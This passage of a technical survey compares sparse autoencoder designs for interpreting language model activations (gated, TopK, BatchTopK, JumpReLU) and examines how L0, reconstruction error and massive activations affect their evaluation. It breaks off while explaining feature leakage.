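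Wright and Sharkey (2024) made this argument in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* and measured the effect in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. To correct this, they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder, along with a scaling factor for each latent, without the penalty. This cut the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the rise in perplexity that the reconstructions caused. However, the one-latent argument was incomplete, because it does not predict their finding that latents that fired frequently needed larger corrections.

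Another option is to change the shape of the penalty. *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning* (Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues, February 2024) proposed replacing L1 with the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1. Shrinking a strongly active latent therefore barely reduces the penalty.

### Gated SAEs

In an ordinary SAE, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The penalty is needed for the first and harmful to the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two. Their encoder, developed at Google DeepMind, computes

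- gate = 1 if W_g x̄ + b_g > 0, and 0 otherwise
- strength = ReLU(W_m x̄ + b_m)
- z = gate × strength

Each row of W_m points in the same direction as the corresponding row of W_g and differs only in length, so the second computation adds just two trainable numbers per latent.

Suppose a latent's encoder row gives 2 when its feature is present and 0.3, through interference, when it is absent. An ordinary ReLU encoder needs a bias of −0.3 to remove the false reading, which also cuts the correct one to 1.7. A gated encoder can set the gate's bias to −0.5 and the strength's bias to 0, which removes the false reading and leaves the correct one at 2.

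The L1 penalty applies only to the values that feed the gate. The auxiliary loss that trains those values uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the penalty from distorting the dictionary. This loss requires a second reconstruction, which adds 50% to the computation in each training step. The researcher still has to choose λ and then measure the resulting L0.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on three language models with up to 7 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries that were 50% wider. At many of the sites, the gated SAEs reached the same fidelity with half the L0, and their reconstructions were no longer too short.

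Removing shrinkage accounted for little of this improvement. When the researchers froze the directions of a trained ordinary SAE and relearned only the scale and bias of each latent, the shrinkage disappeared, but most of the gap to the gated SAE remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also led the ordinary SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their method, which OpenAI first released in 2024, computes every latent's encoder value, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero:

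z = TopK(W_e x̄)

The loss contains only the reconstruction error, plus an auxiliary term against dead latents. The idea comes from the k-sparse autoencoders that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey described in 2013. The researcher chooses K, and L0 equals K on every token. (In principle some of the K largest values could be negative, but Gao and colleagues found that they almost never are for sensible choices of K.)

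TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so their active values should not shrink. To check this, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active in each trained SAE and recomputed their values to reconstruct the activation as well as possible. In ReLU SAEs the values rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them. In TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and went in both directions. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with the result for gated SAEs.

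TopK can leave many latents dead, because a latent outside the top K receives no gradient from the reconstruction. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died. Gao and colleagues initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responded to its own decoder direction. They also used the auxiliary term to train dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% of the latents were dead.

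The more basic weakness is that every token gets the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues themselves call "likely suboptimal". A token in the middle of a technical argument presumably involves more concepts than a comma. Here are two tokens with four candidate latents each and K = 2. For simplicity, the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length one, so leaving out a latent with value v adds v² to the squared error.

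| | Encoder values | TopK keeps | The best four overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy token | 5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 5, 0.3 | 5 |
| Hard token | 4, 3, 2, 1.5 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Total squared error | | 6.30 | 2.39 |

TopK keeps a second latent that contributes almost nothing on the easy token, and has to drop a latent with a value of 2 on the hard one. Moving one latent from the easy token to the hard one cuts the error by more than half and leaves the average L0 unchanged. The unneeded latent also makes the easy token's code somewhat harder to interpret, since a reader would see a second "active concept" that may be only interference.

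### BatchTopK

The last column of the table shows BatchTopK, the method described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). It keeps the n × K largest latent values across a batch of n activations. The average L0 is therefore exactly K in every training batch, but individual tokens can use more or fewer than K latents.

K doesn't have to be a whole number. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 1.8. In a batch of 500 activations, this means keeping the 900 largest values.

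In the BatchTopK SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. A cluster of very low counts came from the marker that opens each text, whose activation contains little information. TopK would have activated K latents for that marker every time.

During training, a token's code depends on which other tokens are in its batch. If this continued after training, the same sentence could get different latents on different occasions. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest value kept in each of many batches and take the average. A latent is then active whenever its value exceeds this threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which attempts to give latents a memory across tokens, uses the same two steps.

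After the conversion, the average L0 is no longer fixed at K. It should stay close to K on text like the training data, but it can rise on text that pushes more latents above the threshold.

The single threshold is also a limitation because it applies the same cutoff to latents whose values have different ranges. A value of 0.9 may be strong evidence for a concept if the latent's values normally lie between 0.5 and 1, but noise if they normally lie between 5 and 10.

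### Budgets and prices

TopK fixes the maximum number of features that can be active for each input, while an L1 penalty discourages activity by adding a term to the training loss in proportion to the size of the activations. The two methods are closely related, because for any fixed limit one can usually find a penalty strength that would have led to the same choice of active features.

Suppose each active latent adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss, whatever its value. Keeping a latent with value v reduces the squared error by v², so this lowers the loss only if v² is greater than λ. For the easy token in the table, TopK keeps 0.3 and drops 0.2, which is the right choice if λ is between 0.04 and 0.09. For the hard token, it keeps 3 and drops 2, which is right only if λ is between 4 and 9. TopK in effect applies a penalty per latent that is at least 44 times as large for the hard token as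 for the easy one. BatchTopK's choice corresponds to a single penalty for both tokens, between 2.25 and 4.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the limit on active latents in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which turn a constraint into a penalty. TopK has a separate multiplier for each activation, and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. With an explicit penalty, the researcher chooses the multiplier in advance, and the number of active latents depends on that choice.

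A fixed K makes SAEs easy to compare, because two SAEs with K = 50 have the same average L0 by construction. A penalty weight λ is harder to transfer between settings. If the activations in one layer are twice as long as those in another, every v² is four times as large, and the same λ allows many more active latents. Researchers who use penalties therefore usually rescale the activations to a standard length first.

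### JumpReLU

The price in this example was a flat charge per active latent, which is an L0 penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found a way to train with one. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ, and its encoder value p passes through the function

JumpReLU(p) = p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

The loss is ‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₀. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, without shrinkage. A gated SAE with shared encoder directions computes the same function but trains with a different loss.

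The threshold θ poses the same problem for gradient descent as L0 does. Raising θ from 1.00 to 1.01 changes the loss only if the latent's encoder value lies between those two numbers, so for almost any single activation the slope with respect to θ is exactly zero.

The *average* loss over many activations does have a useful slope, because a few values always lie close to the threshold. The slope is

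(B − λ) × q(θ)

Here B is the average increase in reconstruction error when a latent right at its threshold switches off, and q(θ) is the density of encoder values at the threshold. If B is smaller than λ, the latent's weakest activations reduce the error by less, on average, than the penalty they add, so the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. When the directions are perpendicular, B is θ², so the threshold settles at √λ, which agrees with the rule that v² must exceed λ.

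We can estimate q(θ) from a batch by counting the values in a narrow window around the threshold. If the window has width 0.1 and contains 20 of 1,000 values, the estimated density is 20 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.2. Raising θ by 0.01 would then switch the latent off on about 0.2% of activations.

In practice, a *straight-through estimator* does this count implicitly. The SAE computes its output with the true step function, but the software computes gradients as if the step were a steep ramp across a window of width ε. The ramp's slope with respect to θ is −1/ε inside the window and zero outside. Neural network researchers had long used versions of this method without much justification. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that, for the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE, it gives exactly the windowed estimate of the average loss's slope. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few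 values fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide.

In this original version, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The rest of the SAE learns from the reconstruction error alone, as in TopK.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs disturbed the model's predictions less than gated SAEs did, and about as much as TopK SAEs or slightly less. They also avoid the sorting step of TopK and the auxiliary loss of gated SAEs. However, both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000.

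The researcher has to find λ by trial and error here too, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a variant that penalises the squared relative distance between L0 and a chosen target.

The original recipe is also hard to train, at least according to the 2025 LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. Its author, who worked on *Sparse but Wrong*, found that during the first billion tokens L0 hardly dropped and raising λ seemed to have no effect. The method never worked in small artificial examples.

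The post recommends a recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, keep the JumpReLU function and the straight-through estimator, but make several changes:

- They replace the count of active latents with the sum of tanh(4v), where v is the latent's value times the length of its direction. A latent at 0.1 pays 0.38, one at 0.5 pays 0.96, and anything above 1 pays practically the full price of 1.
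- They let gradients pass through the jump to all of the SAE's parameters, so that the encoder also learns to be sparse.
- They add a small penalty on latents that do *not* fire, which pulls dead latents back towards their thresholds.
- They begin with about 10,000 latents firing on each activation, and raise λ steadily from zero over the whole run.

The team had not tested all of these choices separately, so it isn't clear which matter most. In the LessWrong author's experience, the result trains as easily as an L1 SAE, changing λ changes L0, and training takes far fewer tokens. In toy examples, L0 also tends to settle near the true number of active features.

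### Letting the data choose the number

All of these designs need someone to choose K or λ. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, tried to get the number of latents from the activation itself. If the dictionary's directions had length one and were perpendicular, the code would have the same length as the activation, by Pythagoras' theorem. For example, if an activation has length 5 and the encoder values are 4, 3 and 1, the first two values have a combined length of √(16 + 9) = 5, so the SAE should keep only those two.

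The *approximate feature activation* (AFA) SAE adds latents from the largest down until the lengths ‖z‖₂ and ‖x‖₂ roughly match. An extra term in the loss, (‖z‖₂ − ‖x‖₂)², trains the SAE to keep them close.

Real dictionaries are not perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how much this matters. If μ is the largest overlap between two directions and m is the width, the squared length of the code lies between

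‖x‖₂² / (1 + μ(m − 1)) and ‖x‖₂² / (1 − μ(m − 1))

This bound is very weak at realistic sizes. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.019, so μ(m − 1) is at least 311. The lower limit is then less than 1/300 of ‖x‖₂², and the upper limit no longer applies because its denominator is negative. The method therefore depends on the overlaps mostly cancelling out, which may well happen but doesn't follow from the theorem.

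In experiments on three middle layers of GPT-2 Small, the AFA SAE reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK in two of them, but only when the extra loss term had a weight of 1/32. With other weights it did worse than ordinary TopK, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why. The weight therefore still has to be set by hand, and it affects L0 less directly than K does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that AFA SAEs seem to end up with a much higher L0 than people normally consider practical.

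Kola Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest overall description of the activations. This method can only compare SAEs that reconstruct about equally well, so it cannot pick the best L0 for a given width. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary from token to token, but no method yet seems to reliably choose a good average number without human help.

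### Current practice

BatchTopK and JumpReLU are now the standard choices. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the two as nearly equivalent and state of the art. BatchTopK has been more popular, mainly because it is easy to train and its L0 is easy to set. Other designs also use BatchTopK, such as Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes at once.

There is strong evidence that these designs improve on L1 in reconstruction. Teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached this conclusion independently, on different models. The evidence that their latents are more interpretable is much weaker. In the JumpReLU study, five people rated 405 latents from gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and found the three types about equally interpretable. An earlier blind comparison found gated SAEs slightly more interpretable than L1 SAEs, but the difference could have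 been due to chance. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly, and argued only that BatchTopK is similar enough to TopK for its latents to be comparably interpretable.

Bussmann and colleagues' original comparison of the two leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, is hard to interpret. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK beat JumpReLU at every L0 they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations more closely, but it disturbed the model's predictions more at all but the lowest L0. They trained every SAE on 1 billion tokens, whereas the JumpReLU team had used 8 billion. If the original JumpReLU recipe really does little in its first billion tokens, the comparison probably understates what JumpReLU can do.

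Anthropic's recipe removes much of that handicap, and a JumpReLU SAE can give each latent a threshold that suits it. BatchTopK's remaining advantage is that users can set L0 directly. That advantage may not last, since *SynthSAEBench* includes JumpReLU SAEs with an automatic controller that adjusts λ during training to reach a target L0.

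## Measuring sparsity with L0 and plotting it against reconstruction

L0 is easy to compute, but its value for a given SAE depends on which text is used and which tokens are left out. Reconstruction error, the other axis of the usual plot, depends on these choices even more.

### Computing L0

The L0 of an SAE is its count of non-zero latents, averaged over many tokens:

L0 = (total number of non-zero latent values) / (number of tokens)

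If three tokens have 40, 60 and 200 active latents, the mean is 100 and the median is 60. An SAE with these counts has the same L0 as a TopK SAE with K = 100, although none of these tokens uses 100 latents and two use far fewer. The median or a histogram would show the difference, but papers normally report only the mean.

L0 is also the sum of the latents' firing rates. A latent that fires on every token adds 1 to L0, and one that fires on one token in a thousand adds 0.001. If an SAE has an L0 of 50 and ten of its latents are always on, an average of only 40 active latents per token help to tell one token from another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied such dense latents in 2025 and found that some come in pairs with opposite directions. Latent values cannot be negative, so an SAE may use such a pair to store one quantity that can be positive or negative.

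The first token of a text needs separate treatment, because in many models its activation is far larger than the others and depends little on the text. It barely affects the average L0 of a long document, but it can dominate the reconstruction error because the error squares every difference. Only some evaluations leave out the marker that opens each text.

An SAE's L0 also changes with the text it is run on. Delisle and Tan (2026) ran 44 published SAEs on Wikipedia articles in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. One SAE that its makers had labelled with an L0 of 100 averaged 114, and another labelled 129 averaged 127.

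### Typical values

Most SAEs that people download come from a few large collections. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google's download page for one of these models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists three target ranges for L0: "small" (10–20), "medium" (30–60) and "large" (60–150).

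The L0 values that Delisle and Tan measured were:

| Collection | Language model | Widths tested | Measured L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 16,384 to 131,072 | 35–127 |
| Gemma Scope 2, "small" | Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 and 65,536 | 20–24 |
| Gemma Scope 2, "medium" | Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 and 65,536 | 57–62 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and 131,072 | 29–35 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAEs | GPT-2 Small | 32,768 and 131,072 | 32 |

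Some SAEs use higher values, such as K = 192 in EleutherAI's SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Even so, a typical SAE uses well under 1% of its dictionary on any one token.

### Measuring reconstruction error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the reconstruction error from the training loss, ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens. It has no natural scale, because it grows with the square of the activations' length.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) corrects for this by dividing by the error of the crudest possible guess, which is the average activation x̄ for every token:

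FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the average, though a bad SAE can score above 1. Papers often report explained variance instead, which is one minus FVU. Gao and colleagues call FVU "normalized MSE". FVU counts an error of a given size the same in every direction, whether or not the model uses that direction, so an SAE could lose a small component that determines the next word and still have a low FVU.

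To measure how an SAE's reconstruction errors affect the model, researchers record the model's prediction loss on some text, then run it again with the reconstruction in place of the real activation at one layer and see how much the loss rises. For one SAE on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the loss rose from 3.96 to 4.04 nats per token, an 8% rise in perplexity.

Because splice cost is an average, it can be close to zero even when the reconstruction changes the model's behavior, if predictions improve on some tokens and worsen on others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem by comparing the full probability distributions before and after the splice. Neither measure shows whether the latents are interpretable, since copying the activation unchanged would make both zero.

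Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation with its loss when zeros do. The 79% for the one-layer model is an example. Replacing the residual stream with zeros damages predictions so much that even poor SAEs score well. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Gao and colleagues consider the compute comparison more natural, though it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that model family.

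SAEs with higher FVU usually also raise the model's loss more when their reconstructions are spliced in. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between the two measures when they varied the width and held L0 fixed. But the relationship depends on the SAE's design. At the same MSE, TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than the other designs the team tested.

### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

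To draw a trade-off curve, a researcher trains several SAEs of the same design and width on the same activations, each with a different K or penalty weight. Each SAE is plotted as one point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis. The curve slopes downwards because error falls as L0 rises. If one design's curve lies below another's, it has less error at every L0. If the curves cross, the better design depends on the L0.

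Four Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, again as Delisle and Tan measured them, give two points on each of two curves:

| Width | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 42.0 | 24.5% |
| 16,384 | 81.5 | 20.6% |
| 65,536 | 38.0 | 21.3% |
| 65,536 | 73.6 | 17.7% |

At an L0 of about 40, quadrupling the width lowers the FVU from 24.5% to 21.3%. The wider SAE with 38 active latents does almost as well as the narrower one with 82. A new design could therefore appear to halve L0 just because it uses a larger dictionary, so a fair comparison needs equal widths.

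The curves that Gao and colleagues published became the model for later papers. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a clearly lower reconstruction error than an L1-trained ReLU SAE at the same L0, and did about as well as a gated SAE. When they fixed L0 at 128 and increased the width, the error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU. Only TopK could hit 128 exactly, so they estimated the other methods' errors at that L0 by interpolating between the SAEs they had.

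An SAE with a lower curve can have worse features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could store a separate direction for every possible activation. It would have no error and the lowest possible L0, but would reveal nothing about structure. A better curve can also come with worse features at ordinary settings, and in tests with the benchmark suite SAEBench, improving the trade-off did not reliably improve the suite's other measures of quality.

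### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues also fitted formulas to predict the error of an SAE before training it. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations with the best use of a given amount of compute, they found

normalized MSE ≈ 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. Ten times as much compute shrinks the second term by about 18%, and the first term never shrinks. They themselves call this way of choosing a size "arguably unprincipled". What people want from an SAE is its latents, and a wider SAE can reach a lower error simply because it has more directions to choose from.

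Their second formula therefore describes SAEs trained until they stop improving. For width n and K active latents, it is

normalized MSE ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

Putting in some typical values gives:

| | K = 32 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 latents | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 latents | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Limit as width grows | 0.20 | 0.18 |

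The term that multiplies ln K by ln n means that extra width helps more when K is larger. The reducible part of the error falls as n^(−0.16) at K = 32 and as n^(−0.22) at K = 128. The second exponential does not contain n, so according to the formula the error at K = 32 cannot fall below 0.20, however wide the dictionary is.

An infinitely wide SAE would have no error, so that floor describes only the widths that Gao and colleagues tried. They had not expected a floor, and suggest that some of the activation is unstructured noise or has structure that sparse directions do not capture. The formula also fails when K approaches the number of dimensions, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

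Two other trends increase the compute needed to train large SAEs. The number of training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4, so an SAE ten times as wide needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. At a fixed K, larger language models also needed wider SAEs to reach the same error.

### The cost of a code in bits

A trade-off curve shows L0 and error, but it doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and it treats width as free. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, who choose the shortest description among SAEs with equal error, measure its length in bits. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each active latent, the message must specify which latent it is, which takes log₂ n bits for a dictionary of n latents, and how strongly it fires, which takes B bits. The total is at most about

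L0 × (B + log₂ n)

The decoder itself also has to be sent, but only once, so its cost per activation becomes negligible with enough data.

One public SAE for GPT-2 Small has an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. If each active latent needs 7 bits for its value and 14.6 bits for its index, the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAE's advantage, because its code recovers only 93% of the variance.

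At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. This code would be the sparsest, with an L0 of 1, but again not the shortest, because naming the entry would take about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993, apparently because they multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7.)

By this formula, lowering the L0 of the GPT-2 SAE from 65 to 60 while keeping the error the same would shorten the message only if the dictionary needed fewer than about 87,000 latents, 3.5 times its present width.

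Description length can also decide whether a combination of two concepts deserves its own latent. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, because it never uses two latents at once. Its message is not always shorter. Here we count only the bits needed to say which latents are on, using a code suited to how often each one fires:

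| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The extra latent is worth having if A and B nearly always occur together, but not if they are independent. Minimizing L0 would add it in both cases.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of many widths to the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, while wide SAEs with a low L0 learned something close to whole digits from the training set. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is attractive, but digits are obviously made of strokes, and the researchers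 did not run the same test on a language model.

### Certifying a reconstruction

Splice cost is a measurement on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn it into a guarantee about all text from the same source. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the SAE on calibration text, keeping the 64 strongest latents each time, and collect every latent that appears. This set is the pool.
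2. On fresh text, measure the loss of the spliced model using only latents from the pool, the average gap between the losses of the original and spliced models, and how often the text needs a latent outside the pool.
3. Add these up, with a margin for the limited sample. The total is an upper limit on the original model's true loss that holds with 95% confidence.

In symbols, without the margin, the limit is

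R(original) ≤ R(spliced) + gap + Δ × (rate of missing latents)

where R is the expected loss and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. (They blend each prediction with a uniform guess so that losses cannot be infinite.) An SAE passes if the limit is below the loss of a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens.

SAEs for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B all passed with between 2,000 and about 5,000 samples, though in Llama the result depended on the layer. At layer 30, the terms added up to 7.2 bits (6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05), below the 17.0 bits of uniform guessing. At layer 4, they added up to 26.3 bits, and layers 4 to 16 would not pass with any amount of extra text.

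This test is very easy to pass. The spliced model's loss already includes the increase caused by the SAE, and the gap term adds that increase again, so the limit is roughly the original loss plus twice the increase. Llama's own loss here was 5.3 bits, so an SAE can pass even if it adds more than 5 bits per token. The SAE at layer 20 passes with enough text, although it raises the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits and preserves the model's top prediction only 36% of the time. A fail is therefore more informative than a pass, which doesn't show that the reconstruction is a close substitute for the activation.

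Even the failures may be due more to the test than to the layers. The Llama SAEs were built to use 192 latents, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed them only 64. When they allowed 128 at layer 30, the SAE passed their stricter version of the test with about 1,000 samples instead of 5,000. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE with K = 64 on layer 16 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and splicing it in worsened the model's predictions by only about 0.13 bits.

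### When one direction dominates the score

FVU has a more serious weakness in models with *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. Early layers produce these values, which cause later layers to attend to those tokens. Massive activations can also concentrate most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

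If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

Suppose the first principal component (PC1) holds 99% of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, so the SAE explains 99.8% of the total variance despite missing a fifth of the variance outside PC1.

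In an extreme case, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1. The usual score, based on total variance, therefore understated the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. In GPT-2, the SAEs left 0.44% of the total variance and 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

The size of this effect depends on the length of the passages. For a published SAE on a small Pythia model, the FVU was 2.4% on passages of 128 tokens and 11.9% on passages of 2,049 tokens, where first tokens are rarer. The error outside PC1 hardly changed (19% and 18%). Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to about 4% in GPT-2 and 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations.

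This affects some published SAEs more than others. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside PC1 is typically about twice the reported error. In OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the two are almost equal because OpenAI first rescales every activation to the same length.

#### Important latents that do not recur

Massive activations also distort the ranking of latents by importance. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when each was set to zero. They then retrained the SAE from other random starts and counted a latent as recurring if the new dictionary had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 latents did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random, although one would expect the most important latents to recur most reliably.

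This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose PC1 is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and the activation is (6, 0, 0). One latent with direction (1, 0, 0) and value 6 rebuilds it. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with value 5, because their second components cancel. An SAE trained from another random start might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. Each direction in one pair has a cosine of only 0.36 with each direction in the other, so neither pair would count as shared.

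These partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call *tiles*, look important because removing one breaks the cancellation. Without the second latent of the first pair, the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0), with a large false component along the second axis. The researchers checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 latent, leaving PC1 intact. In four models, this caused 88–100% of the damage.

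TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it doesn't favor the single aligned latent over the pair when it allows more latents than needed. An L1 penalty does, because the values add up to 6 for the aligned latent and 10 for the pair. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of recurring latents among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, and changed L0 and the error by less than 1%. The field largely abandoned L1 because of shrinkage, but ReLU SAEs trained with it did not have the problem in any model, while BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU did.

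#### Removing the direction before training

The proposed fix, called *PC1 bypass*, subtracts each activation's component along PC1, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. The model still needs PC1: deleting it from Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | PC1 share of variance | FVU outside PC1, before → after | Top-50 latents shared, before → after | Reduction in splice cost |
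|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 6% → 99.5% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 87% → 93.5% | 5% |

Reconstruction improves because the SAE no longer uses its limited number of active latents to represent PC1. Without the bypass, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2 and Qwen. The bypass adds one number per token, but when K was lowered to 63 to compensate, 99% of the improvement remained in Qwen and 68–80% in three other models.

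People with a trained SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining by excluding latents noticeably aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. This removed at most 4% of the live latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 were shared.

The evidence that the new top latents are more useful is mixed. Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. Success rose from 0% to 37.5% in one Pythia model, but only to 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen. Classifiers built on 20 latents were about as accurate with the bypass as without it. The instability depends partly on the measure of importance. When they replaced a latent's non-zero values in GPT-2 with other typical values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 were shared even without the bypass. The same test in a larger Pythia model gave only 27.5%, so zeroing doesn't fully explain the instability.

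These SAEs were also small by current standards, with four latents per dimension and 5 million training activations. The activations came from short passages, which gives first tokens unusual weight. The FVU split is still arithmetically valid, and reporting the error outside PC1 takes almost no extra work. The bypass mainly changes which latents rank highest. Across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of latents recurred in another run, with or without the bypass.

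## What goes wrong when too few or too many features are allowed

L0 affects which directions the SAE learns as well as how many latents fire. Choosing a point on the trade-off curve is therefore more than a matter of taste between simpler codes at low L0 and closer reconstructions at high L0. If L0 is too low, training can turn a correct dictionary into one whose latents each mix several features.

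### How a missing feature leaks into other latents

Suppose that activations contain two features whose directions, f₀ and f₁, are perpendicular unit vectors. Each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. The SAE has a latent that equals 1 when f₁ is present and 0 otherwise, but it has no latent for f₀. Ideally, the latent's decoder vector would be f₁, but that doesn't minimise the squared error.

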